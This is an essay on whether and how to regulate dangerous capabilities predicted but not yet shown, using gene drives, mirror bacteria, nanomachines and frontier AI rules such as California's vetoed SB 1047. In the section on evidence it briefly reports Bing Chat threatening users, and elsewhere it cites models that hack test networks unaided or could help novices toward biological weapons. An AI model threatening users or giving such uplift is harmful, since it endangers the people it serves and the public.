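# Oversight of dangerous capabilities that are predicted but not yet demonstrated

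## What a hypothesised capability is, and when rules about it can be written

Scientists sometimes predict that a technology will be able to do something dangerous before anyone has shown it doing so. Governments, research funders and laboratories can then immediately set up a procedure for examining the work, or wait until somebody proves the danger is real. Biologists faced this choice in the 1970s with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), and again in the 2010s with experiments meant to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. AI developers and their regulators face it now with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

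A capability is something that a technology, an organism or an AI model can do. A hypothesised capability is one that somebody has predicted on stated grounds but nobody has yet demonstrated. The stated grounds separate it from a mere worry because they give other people a mechanism to check.

A capability is separate from the intent to use it and from the harm it does. Most people who work on gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population, want to stop malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* (2026). The possible harm still includes the extinction of a species that nobody meant to affect. Harm can also happen without bad intent. *Mirror Life Threats*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists both laboratory escape and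 deliberate misuse as dangers of a mirror organism, a hypothetical living thing built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. A rule about capabilities covers both dangers, including the escape that a rule about intent alone would miss, but it also applies to people with excellent reasons for their work.

### A scale of evidence

Evidence that a capability is real comes in degrees. The table gives five, each with an example as things stood in December 2026.

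| Step | What people have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argued from theory | A mechanism on paper | An AI system that gives whoever builds it first a decisive advantage over all rivals |
| 2. Precursors exist | Some technology or result that the capability needs | A mirror organism: chemists can make mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell |
| 3. Shown in a proxy test | A result from something easier or safer than the capability | A gene drive that changes a wild population: drives work in laboratory insects, but nobody has released one |
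| 4. Demonstrated | An observation of the capability itself | An AI model that breaks into a computer network unaided, as Claude Mythos Preview did on a test network in April 2026 |
| 5. Has caused harm | Victims | AI imitation of a real person's voice or face, which criminals use for fraud |

Some of these placements are arguable. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) counts the decisive advantage among "questionable future visions". It adds that leading AI companies often promote the idea and that it frequently serves as an argument against oversight. Someone who believes in the decisive advantage would answer that today's models are already precursors.

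The scale measures only the evidence for a capability, not the harm it could do. A capability known only from theory may threaten far more people than one that has already caused harm.

### Gene drives, 2003 to 2026

Gene drives have moved up most of this scale, and the dates are public. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) described the early history and proposed the RNA-guided method that changed its course.

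In ordinary sexual reproduction, a gene on one chromosome of a pair has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. A gene drive raises that chance by encoding an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut using the drive-carrying chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. Because both chromosomes now carry the drive, nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the same copying happens in them. Over several dozen generations, a drive can in theory reach every member of a population, even if it makes each carrier a little less fit. Drives cannot work in viruses or bacteria, because these do not reproduce sexually. They would also be too slow to be practical in humans. A century after the birth of an edited person, a driven change would be only four times as common as an ordinary one.

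In 2003, Austin Burt proposed gene drives built on cutting enzymes. For the next decade, cutting was the main difficulty, because the natural enzymes Burt had in mind are very hard to redirect to a new stretch of DNA. The drives that researchers built could spread only through laboratory mosquitoes and fruit flies that already had the enzyme's target engineered into them. These were therefore proxy tests, and their results were not very encouraging. The enzyme cut its target 72% of the time in the mosquitoes and 37% in the flies. Two newer kinds of enzyme did better in flies (86% and 70%), but the drives built with them were unstable. After a single round of copying, only 75% of one kind of drive and 40% of the other were intact enough to copy themselves again.

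CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, supplied the missing precursor. A short guide RNA can direct its cutting enzyme, Cas9, to almost any DNA sequence. Esvelt and colleagues argued in July 2014 that Cas9 was "highly likely" to make efficient drives possible in many species. They cited experiments in male fruit flies, where four out of six guide RNAs had produced cutting rates of 85 to 99%, and the two weakest, which cut at rates of about 12% and 56% alone, passed 91% when used together. They also noted that inserting a gene with Cas9 relies on the same copying process that a drive needs. They still called the technology "currently theoretical" and said that nobody could be certain without trying.

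They published the idea before building a gene drive so that people could debate it first. The paper called for public discussion and proposed safeguards, including a "reversal" drive that could overwrite an earlier one, though it might not undo any ecological damage already done. A separate article for policymakers described gaps in regulation. US rules at the time would have treated a gene drive as a veterinary medicine or a toxin, and US security rules covered lists of named pathogens and toxins that did not include drives.

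The demonstration came within a year, when Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier reported a CRISPR drive in fruit flies early in 2015. *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control* (2015) gives its transmission rate as 97%, compared with 25% under ordinary inheritance. Gantz and Bier had kept the flies in an insectary suitable for disease-carrying mosquitoes and let only one person handle them. But the enzyme and its guide were in a single package, and critics objected that nobody could have recalled the drive once it had started.

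Since then, Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues (2025) have taken the work to Tanzania, where malaria is common, but kept it under containment (*Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania*). Nobody has ever released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild, according to *Common questions about gene drive* (2026) by Target Malaria, a consortium developing them. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2026), which supports the research, expects no proposals for field trials for at least five years.

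Whether gene drives count as demonstrated depends on how the capability is defined. A gene drive copied itself into nearly all the offspring of a laboratory insect in 2015, but the evidence that one can change a wild population still comes only from proxy tests. A rule that starts to apply "once the capability is demonstrated" would therefore have started in 2015 if the capability is copying in the laboratory, but would not have started yet if it is changing a wild population.

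### Three moments for writing a rule

Rule-makers can act before anyone has demonstrated the capability (pre-emptive review), after a demonstration but before serious harm (a demonstration-triggered rule), or after harm or a near miss (a post-incident rule).

Esvelt and colleagues wanted pre-emptive rules for gene drives, but the field's first rules were demonstration-triggered. In July 2015, a few months after the fly result, researchers including the makers of the fly agreed on voluntary interim recommendations for laboratories while formal national guidelines were still in preparation. The researchers asked laboratories to use at least two independent forms of confinement wherever possible. For example, a laboratory could work where the species has no wild population, or keep the enzyme's gene apart from the rest of the drive so that escaped insects could not spread the whole drive. They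 also asked laboratories not to send each other drive-carrying organisms until formal guidelines existed. No gene drive incident has occurred, so there are no post-incident rules.

In most other fields, rules are normally written after an incident. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes environmental regulation as often stuck in "catch-up mode". Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article counts this approach as a success on the whole, provided that nature can tolerate the delay without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. Because cars do not reproduce, a regulator who acts ten years late still faces roughly the problem that sales figures predict. Delay is riskier with anything that reproduces, because the problem can grow on its own in the meantime.

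### Measures, from monitoring to a ban

The moment of a rule and its strictness are separate choices. From mildest to strictest, the main measures are:

- Monitoring, in which somebody keeps watch on a field without restricting it. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2018 that synthetic biology needed regular horizon scanning and set up a process in 2022, as Third World Network recounts. Engineered gene drives were among the first five topics, and so was the use of AI in synthetic biology.
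- Notification, in which the people doing the work must tell an authority or those it may affect. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, requires this of states when a release may send harmful organisms across a border.
- Case-by-case review, in which an authority examines each project and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse. The US policy on high-risk biology of July 2026 sets up a procedure of this sort.
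- A bar on funding, in which funders refuse to pay. The work stays legal for anyone with other money. NTI wants funders to restrict money for high-risk mirror biology in this way.
- A moratorium, which halts a kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met.
- A legal ban, which lasts until lawmakers repeal it.

The order is approximate. In a field that depends on public grants, a ban on funding may restrict research more than a moratorium that nobody enforces.

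Pre-emptive review is not the same as a ban, though people often argue as if it were, and the gene drive negotiations show the difference. Campaigners asked for a moratorium at the biodiversity convention's meeting in Cancún in December 2016, but Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* reports that the final agreement only urged caution in field tests. Andrea Crisanti, who works on malaria drives at Imperial College London, was relieved, because he had feared that a moratorium would scare off funders and make even the research harder. In November 2018 the convention's members agreed to evaluate projects case by case, with input from local communities. According to The Scientist's *No Ban on Gene Drives*, some observers took this as permission to go ahead, while Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, an environmental campaign organisation, stressed that the text mentioned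 risks and no benefits.

Either way, the research continued, and the Tanzanian mosquitoes came seven years after the decision. In 2024 the convention's members welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms, and Target Malaria also approved of it. In 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature voted on both kinds of measure at one congress. They adopted a policy on synthetic biology with 88% in favour and narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically modified wild species, according to *Innovation Wins* by Revive & Restore, which campaigned for that outcome. If the moratorium lost only narrowly, many members must have voted for both the policy and the moratorium.

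A slow enough review can still have the effect of a ban, and twelve years after the CRISPR proposal there has been no release. It is hard to blame the reviewers for that, because the Outreach Network names technical progress, social acceptance and political will as conditions alongside regulatory approval. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that Target Malaria is still working with regulators and communities in Uganda on strains that contain no drive.

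### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for good evidence before choosing a measure tends to go wrong, even though it would be simpler. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society could control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies, customers and institutions have arranged themselves around the technology, and control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge on the first half of this problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

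Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that many people who cite the dilemma stop there. Collingridge went on to recommend decisions that are easy to correct. He advised keeping several technical options open and, where nobody knows what a mistake would cost to put right, preferring the option with low fixed costs. By that standard, a review, which a funder can tighten or drop, is a better first step than a statute. But the same standard applied to the technology supports strictness, at least at the point of release, because a self-spreading organism is about as hard to correct as anything people make.

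The dilemma is worse in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines three cases in which experts feared that research itself could cause a catastrophe: recombinant DNA, the influenza experiments, and particle colliders. The article finds that knowledge was extremely poor in all three, and experts disagreed even on whether the danger deserved attention. But control was unusually strong, because public agencies funded much of the work, reviewed the proposals and could impose a moratorium, and the researchers largely knew one another. Early control of research is therefore easier than Collingridge's account of whole industries might suggest. It is less clear whether that control achieved anything. The article acknowledges that, with knowledge this poor, the risk assessments may have been little more than ritual and the good outcomes may have been luck.

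AI fits the dilemma more closely. Ojanen and colleagues think it is perhaps most apparent there, because the risks of AI systems are hard to forecast until companies have deployed them at scale. They also describe a "pacing problem", in which the technology keeps changing during the years it takes to pass a law. The UCLA article includes AI among the technologies whose single name covers many different activities, so a rule written for everything under that name can easily cover too much or too little. When Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024, the panel agreed that whether regulation lasts will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail.

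Gene drives raise doubt about the other half of the dilemma, the claim that control is easy early on. Esvelt and colleagues warned that any of a fast-growing number of laboratories with Cas9 expertise could try to build one. In 2014 no industry existed to resist a rule and no established users would have needed compensation, but regulators had less than a year before the first fly with a gene drive was made.

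## The objection that such review governs a hypothesis

A gene drive rule ready in time for the first CRISPR fly would have had to govern an idea that existed only on paper. Many people object to such rules, arguing that a prediction is not enough to justify a review that takes time and money and may stop a project. Politicians, investors and computer scientists have made versions of this objection in the American dispute over AI regulation, some much stronger than others.

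### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent AI catastrophes that had never happened. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model under their direct control. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

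Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected partly to the bill's scope. It covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic uses. Newsom also objected to the grounds for the bill, writing that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

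In the same message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Both statements can be true only if evidence includes something other than observed harm. Newsom seems to have thought so, because he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not say how much evidence of this kind would be enough. Wiener, in a statement published by the California State Senate, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He pointed out that the developers themselves acknowledge the risks are real and growing, and he added that nobody can enforce their voluntary promises.

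The demand for evidence of danger is also stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. A safety plan is itself evidence, so it is odd to require proof of danger before asking to see one. If the danger was imaginary, developers would have paid no damages under the liability clause, though they would still have paid lawyers and insurers. The demand is strongest for the duty to build in safeguards, because developers would have paid for those whether or not the danger was real.

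### Whether harm has to come first

The simplest version of the objection is that the predicted harm has not occurred. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues made this case against SB 1047 in an open letter to Newsom, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models lead to mass casualties or weapons. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a narrower position in their 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, asking for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI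 Policy* to answer them.

A practical argument for requiring evidence of harm before regulating is that a regulator who has never seen the harm may not know what causes it or which safeguard would stop it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to address home taping in advance. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

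The most direct reply is that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. After the veto, Newsom asked three Californian research leaders for advice on AI policy, which led to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report counts theory, modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence. It argues that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article, including Bommasani, also worked on this report, so some of the people demanding evidence also interpret the term broadly.

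The nuclear example establishes the principle but does not help much with AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory of fission, while Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Their energy industry example is closer to the case of AI. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000 and listed melting ice caps and rising seas as possible consequences. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%. In public, the company described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

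A second reply concerns who holds the evidence. If regulators act only on published evidence, a company has a reason not to produce any. Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985. They print three unattributed quotations, from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the Lofgren letter, and invite the reader to guess the sources. They also describe how AI companies can keep evidence from being produced. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because a court may later read the memo.

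The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks as an argument for acting on hypotheses, because Congress acted only after smoking had been shown to kill people. Researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and cigarette makers' own research confirmed the harm, but Congress did not require even a one-line warning on packets until the mid-1960s. Climate change fits better, because modellers predicted the damage before anyone could measure it. But both examples are dangers that turned out to be real. A fair sample would also include false alarms, which the early fears about recombinant DNA may have been.

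An interest in the outcome also does not make an argument wrong. Casper and colleagues found that five signatories of the 2024 article had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. Two of them, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped produce the California Report, which called for more openness from AI developers.

The best part of the case against waiting is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing knowledge. They list 15 process goals, such as registering frontier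 models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five more. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

A review procedure collects information, as a process rule does, but it also limits what people may do if the reviewers can refuse a project. The argument that ignorance is a reason to act therefore supports registration, reporting and the information-gathering part of review, but not the power to refuse.

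### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma for policymakers in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. Waiting for conclusive evidence is also a decision, and it may leave people unprotected. This differs from Collingridge's dilemma, in which control gets harder as an industry grows. The evidence dilemma would remain even if control stayed easy, because the evidence would still arrive late.

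The dilemma is more acute for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harm from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity as robust. For risks from capabilities that models may gain later, they have only modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that governments should neither wait for definitive proof of every risk nor impose broad restrictions based on speculation.

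The American examples include mistakes in both directions. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers had been urging better security since at least 1976, and in 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count connected machines, compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. By then the weak design was hard to replace. Winter and Bullock draw the opposite lesson. They think the US government's hands-off approach to the internet in those years looks better in hindsight than its attempts to anticipate new technology. Both readings can be right if the mistake was neglecting a security standard and the success was leaving commerce and speech alone, but neither source tests that.

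Since the veto, evidence on AI has accumulated faster than legislatures usually pass laws. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By April 2026, about a year and a half after the veto, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. None of this was a mass-casualty event, so it would not have met the standard in the Lofgren letter, but it suggests that the standard is a bad one for a capability that can arrive within one or two legislative sessions.

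### Probabilities for events that have never happened

Some supporters of early rules cite a probability in place of observed harm, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates are little more than guesses.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does with drivers from the same city. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of an advanced AI system. The second is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large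 ones. Data from nuclear tests also help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

Reviewers must then rely on judgement, and experts disagree widely. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. By the end, the median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.12% or less.

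Track records cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in accuracy does. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars.

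Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability estimate without a method behind it doesn't count as one. They also warn against a modern form of Pascal's wager, in which any probability above zero, multiplied by a large enough catastrophe, justifies almost any measure.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) broadly support the scepticism about numbers. They examined forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Between two surveys of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of a question alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But they find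 other signals more robust, including the growth in computing power, the money investors are committing, and the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models alike.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against policies that depend on a probability estimate. A ban on AI development justified only by a 10% chance of extinction loses its justification if nobody can defend the 10%. Reviewers need to know the steps by which a project might cause harm, but they can examine those steps without agreeing on how likely the worst outcome is. Narayanan and Kapoor's position allows for such review, since they favour policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible.

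They are less careful when they add that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting development makes it worse.

### Costs, incumbents and present harms

Another version of the objection is that a rule imposes certain and immediate burdens, while its benefits depend on a danger that may not exist. The Lofgren letter combined a complaint about "hypothetical risks" with a warning about unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Winter and Bullock use nuclear power to show how much harm such a mistake can do. Heavy regulation arguably kept nuclear power from becoming cheap, and they estimate that the air pollution it could have prevented has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

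Only some of the losses from review are certain. Developers know roughly how much they lose by filling in a form or waiting three months for a committee. The larger loss is the research that nobody attempts, and Sarma and colleagues note that no one can count innovations that people never pursued. Critics who base their case mainly on this loss are also relying on a conjecture, although the nuclear example makes it plausible.

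The cost of review, which is certain, also varies greatly between measures. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to report on their most advanced models to the US Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have obliged about five companies to send one email each every few months. The cost objection has little force against such a light duty. For slower and more expensive reviews, the costs and benefits have to be weighed case by case.

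Early rules can also help the companies that are already ahead, because start-ups often cannot afford the compliance staff that large companies can. Sarma and colleagues list this among the dangers of over-preparing for AGI. Rules that make it harder to publish models openly could concentrate power in a few laboratories.

Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups that the bill would not affect them. Newsom then vetoed the bill, faulting it for ignoring smaller models. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. The final training run for its underlying model had apparently cost less than $6 million. A threshold that exempts small companies also exempts any dangerous models they build. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, because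 an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The last complaint in this group is that speculative dangers take attention from present ones. Sarma and colleagues also list this drawback, and it is real where the same few officials would have to handle both. In California, at least, the legislature addressed both in one session, passing SB 1047 as well as the dozen or more bills on known risks that Newsom signed.

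### The supply of frightening hypotheses

Predictions of disaster are easy to make. If a prediction is enough to justify a procedure, governments will need one for every disaster that someone predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments rightly do not worry much about an alien invasion, and that nobody would take an 80% forecast of one seriously without seeing the evidence. Winter and Bullock make a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible grave harm before science is certain of it. They argue that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it is meant to address.

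The appeal to theory and the evidence dilemma both explain why a government might act before harm occurs, but neither answers this objection, because both would apply to a great many predictions at once. An answer has to include a way of rejecting most hypotheses.

### Which versions survive

The force of each version depends on the measure.

| Version of the objection | Against a reporting duty | Against case-by-case review | Against a ban |
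|---|---|---|---|
| No harm has occurred | Weak: the duty is a way to find out | Moderate: reviewers need some other evidence | Strong, unless demonstrating the capability would itself be dangerous |
| The probabilities are unreliable | Weak: the duty needs no probability | Weak: reviewers need a mechanism | Strong if the case for the ban rests on a number |
| Costs are certain, benefits conjectural | Weak if the duty is light | Moderate: it depends on the delay | Strong |
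| Hypotheses are unlimited | Moderate: many small duties add up | Strong without a test for admission | Strong without a test for admission |
| Rules favour incumbents and distract from present harms | Weak if small companies are exempt | Moderate: delay hurts small laboratories most | Strong if existing products are exempt |

Legislators seem to have reached a similar view. California has since passed SB 53, and New York has passed the RAISE Act. Winter and Bullock describe both as mainly transparency laws, which make frontier developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk. These laws impose something close to the reporting duty in SB 1047, which was the mildest part of that bill.

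### Rules after the demonstration, capacity before it

Sarma and colleagues propose a middle position in which security rules respond mainly to demonstrated capabilities, while governments build the means to detect those capabilities well in advance. A model that can help to design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it yet. Evaluators therefore have to test models before release, which requires skilled staff and access to the developers' systems. Sarma and colleagues would plan this work around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building evaluation capacity too early does far less harm than being caught unprepared. But they would let most labour-market policies follow observed effects on jobs and wages.

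Winter and Bullock dislike early regulation but reach much the same conclusion. They would avoid strict rules for now and spend very heavily on reporting systems, testing, expert staff and protection for whistleblowers. Recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Their case for spending somewhat resembles Pascal's wager, since they would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money for a small chance of helping with something enormous. But taxpayers would pay for it and no developer would have to stop work, so the spending is easier to defend than a ban based on the same reasoning.

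One weakness of the middle position is that a demonstration may not lead to a rule. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. They still advise against committing to a response in advance, because people will dispute what a milestone means and the right response depends on circumstances. Xavier instead wants tighter access controls or independent review to start automatically when a named capability appears. The record that Sarma and colleagues describe is a good argument for Xavier's view, because if policymakers ignored earlier milestones when nothing bound them to act, another demonstration alone is unlikely to move them.

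The middle position also assumes that somebody can demonstrate the capability safely. With AI this is often possible, because a developer can test whether a model breaks into computers on an isolated network and keep the model private. But the only full demonstration of a mirror organism would be to make one, and the only full test of a gene drive that changes a wild population would be to release it. For capabilities like these, a rule that waits for a demonstration comes too late, so any review has to rest on a hypothesis.

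### A test for admitting a hypothesis

A hypothesis deserves a review procedure if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. A stated mechanism. Its proponents can set out, step by step, how the capability would work and cause harm, so that other people can check each step.
2. Existing precursors. At least some of the technologies or results that the capability needs are already real.
3. Hostile expert review. People who understand the subject and would prefer the hypothesis to be false have tried to refute it and have not managed to.
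4. Severe or irreversible harm. If the damage would be modest and easy to repair, a post-incident rule is cheaper.
5. A finding that would refute it. Proponents name in advance a result that would make them give the hypothesis up. Without one, nobody can say when the procedure should end.

The alien invasion fails at the second condition, if not the first. The test does not require a probability, so it avoids disputes over numbers. It does require judgement, particularly about who counts as a hostile expert. Passing the test justifies a review or a reporting duty, but a ban would need a stronger case.

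In mid-2025, one such hypothesis was that an AI model could help a person with only basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The mechanism is plain enough, because a model can give expert-level laboratory instructions to someone who lacks expertise. One precursor is the finding, reported by Bommasani and colleagues, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The harm could be a deliberate epidemic. A controlled trial could refute the hypothesis for a given model if novices who used the model did no better at laboratory work than novices without it. Evaluators would have to repeat the trial as models improved.

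The third condition is the hardest to judge. AI companies have a commercial reason to find their products safe, yet OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 the next month because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Companies may also like their products to seem powerful, so their own assessments should not be the only review. Outside experts have found a serious gap in the argument, because a weapon also requires materials and equipment. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much those barriers hold people back. This gap leaves the hypothesis unproved but does not refute it, so the hypothesis meets the condition.

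Self-replicating nanomachines do not meet the standard of evidence for such review. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves from ordinary matter might spread out of control and consume the living world, a prospect that became known as "grey goo". In a 2004 joint report on nanotechnology, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

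The harm from self-replicating nanomachines would have been as severe as any, and Drexler could point to living cells as proof that molecular machinery can copy itself. But nobody had built even a crude precursor of a mechanical version. Hostile experts had also raised serious objections. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that no mechanical arm could pick up and place individual atoms as such machines would require. It is also hard to think of an experiment that would have changed believers' minds, since they could blame any failure on immature technology.

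The same two academies treated manufactured nanoparticles differently. Some products already contained them, and toxicologists had good reason to suspect that very small particles could harm the lungs. The academies advised factories and laboratories to handle nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and to avoid, as far as possible, releasing them into the environment until researchers knew more.

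## Gathering evidence on something that does not yet exist: mirror life

Mirror organisms, like Drexler's nanomachines, do not exist but could in theory copy themselves and overrun the living world. Scientists take mirror organisms far more seriously because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves and chemists can already make some of the mirror-image parts. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build a mirror organism, asked that nobody do so without strong evidence that it would be safe. Anyone judging their warning has to rely on indirect evidence.

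### Why handedness matters

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life nearly always uses only one of the two. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Biological molecules mostly work by fitting together, so a reversed molecule usually fails to work with the others. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to trying a left glove on a right hand. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, gives the example of mirror glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because natural enzymes cannot metabolise it.

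A mirror bacterium would have all its chiral molecules reversed. Everything inside the cell would still fit together, so it should grow and divide as well as its ordinary counterpart if it had food it could use. The danger would come from its encounters with other living things. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the 38 scientists, describes these encounters in some detail.

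The immune system detects bacteria with chiral receptors, which might not recognise reversed molecules. To make many of its antibodies, the body must first cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, but its enzymes struggle to cut mirror proteins. Bacteria constantly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal kills them. If it failed to detect mirror bacteria, they could multiply in its tissues and perhaps kill it. Ordinary germs usually need special adaptations to infect a particular host, but a mirror bacterium might not, so the same strain could threaten people, livestock and crops.

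Outside the body, a mirror bacterium would face fewer natural threats than ordinary bacteria. Bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, need their host's machinery to read their genes, and a mirror cell's machinery could not read natural DNA. Microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Most antibiotics also depend on handedness, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), doctors could use only the few that do not.

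A mirror bacterium's main weakness would be food, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, grows well in the laboratory on those alone. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists fatty acids and some products of fermentation as nutrients that a mirror bacterium could find inside animals and plants. Mirror versions of microbes that live on carbon dioxide and other simple chemicals would have almost no such disadvantage. A typical mirror bacterium would be less well fed than its natural competitors but would lose fewer cells to viruses and predators, and nobody knows which effect would matter more.

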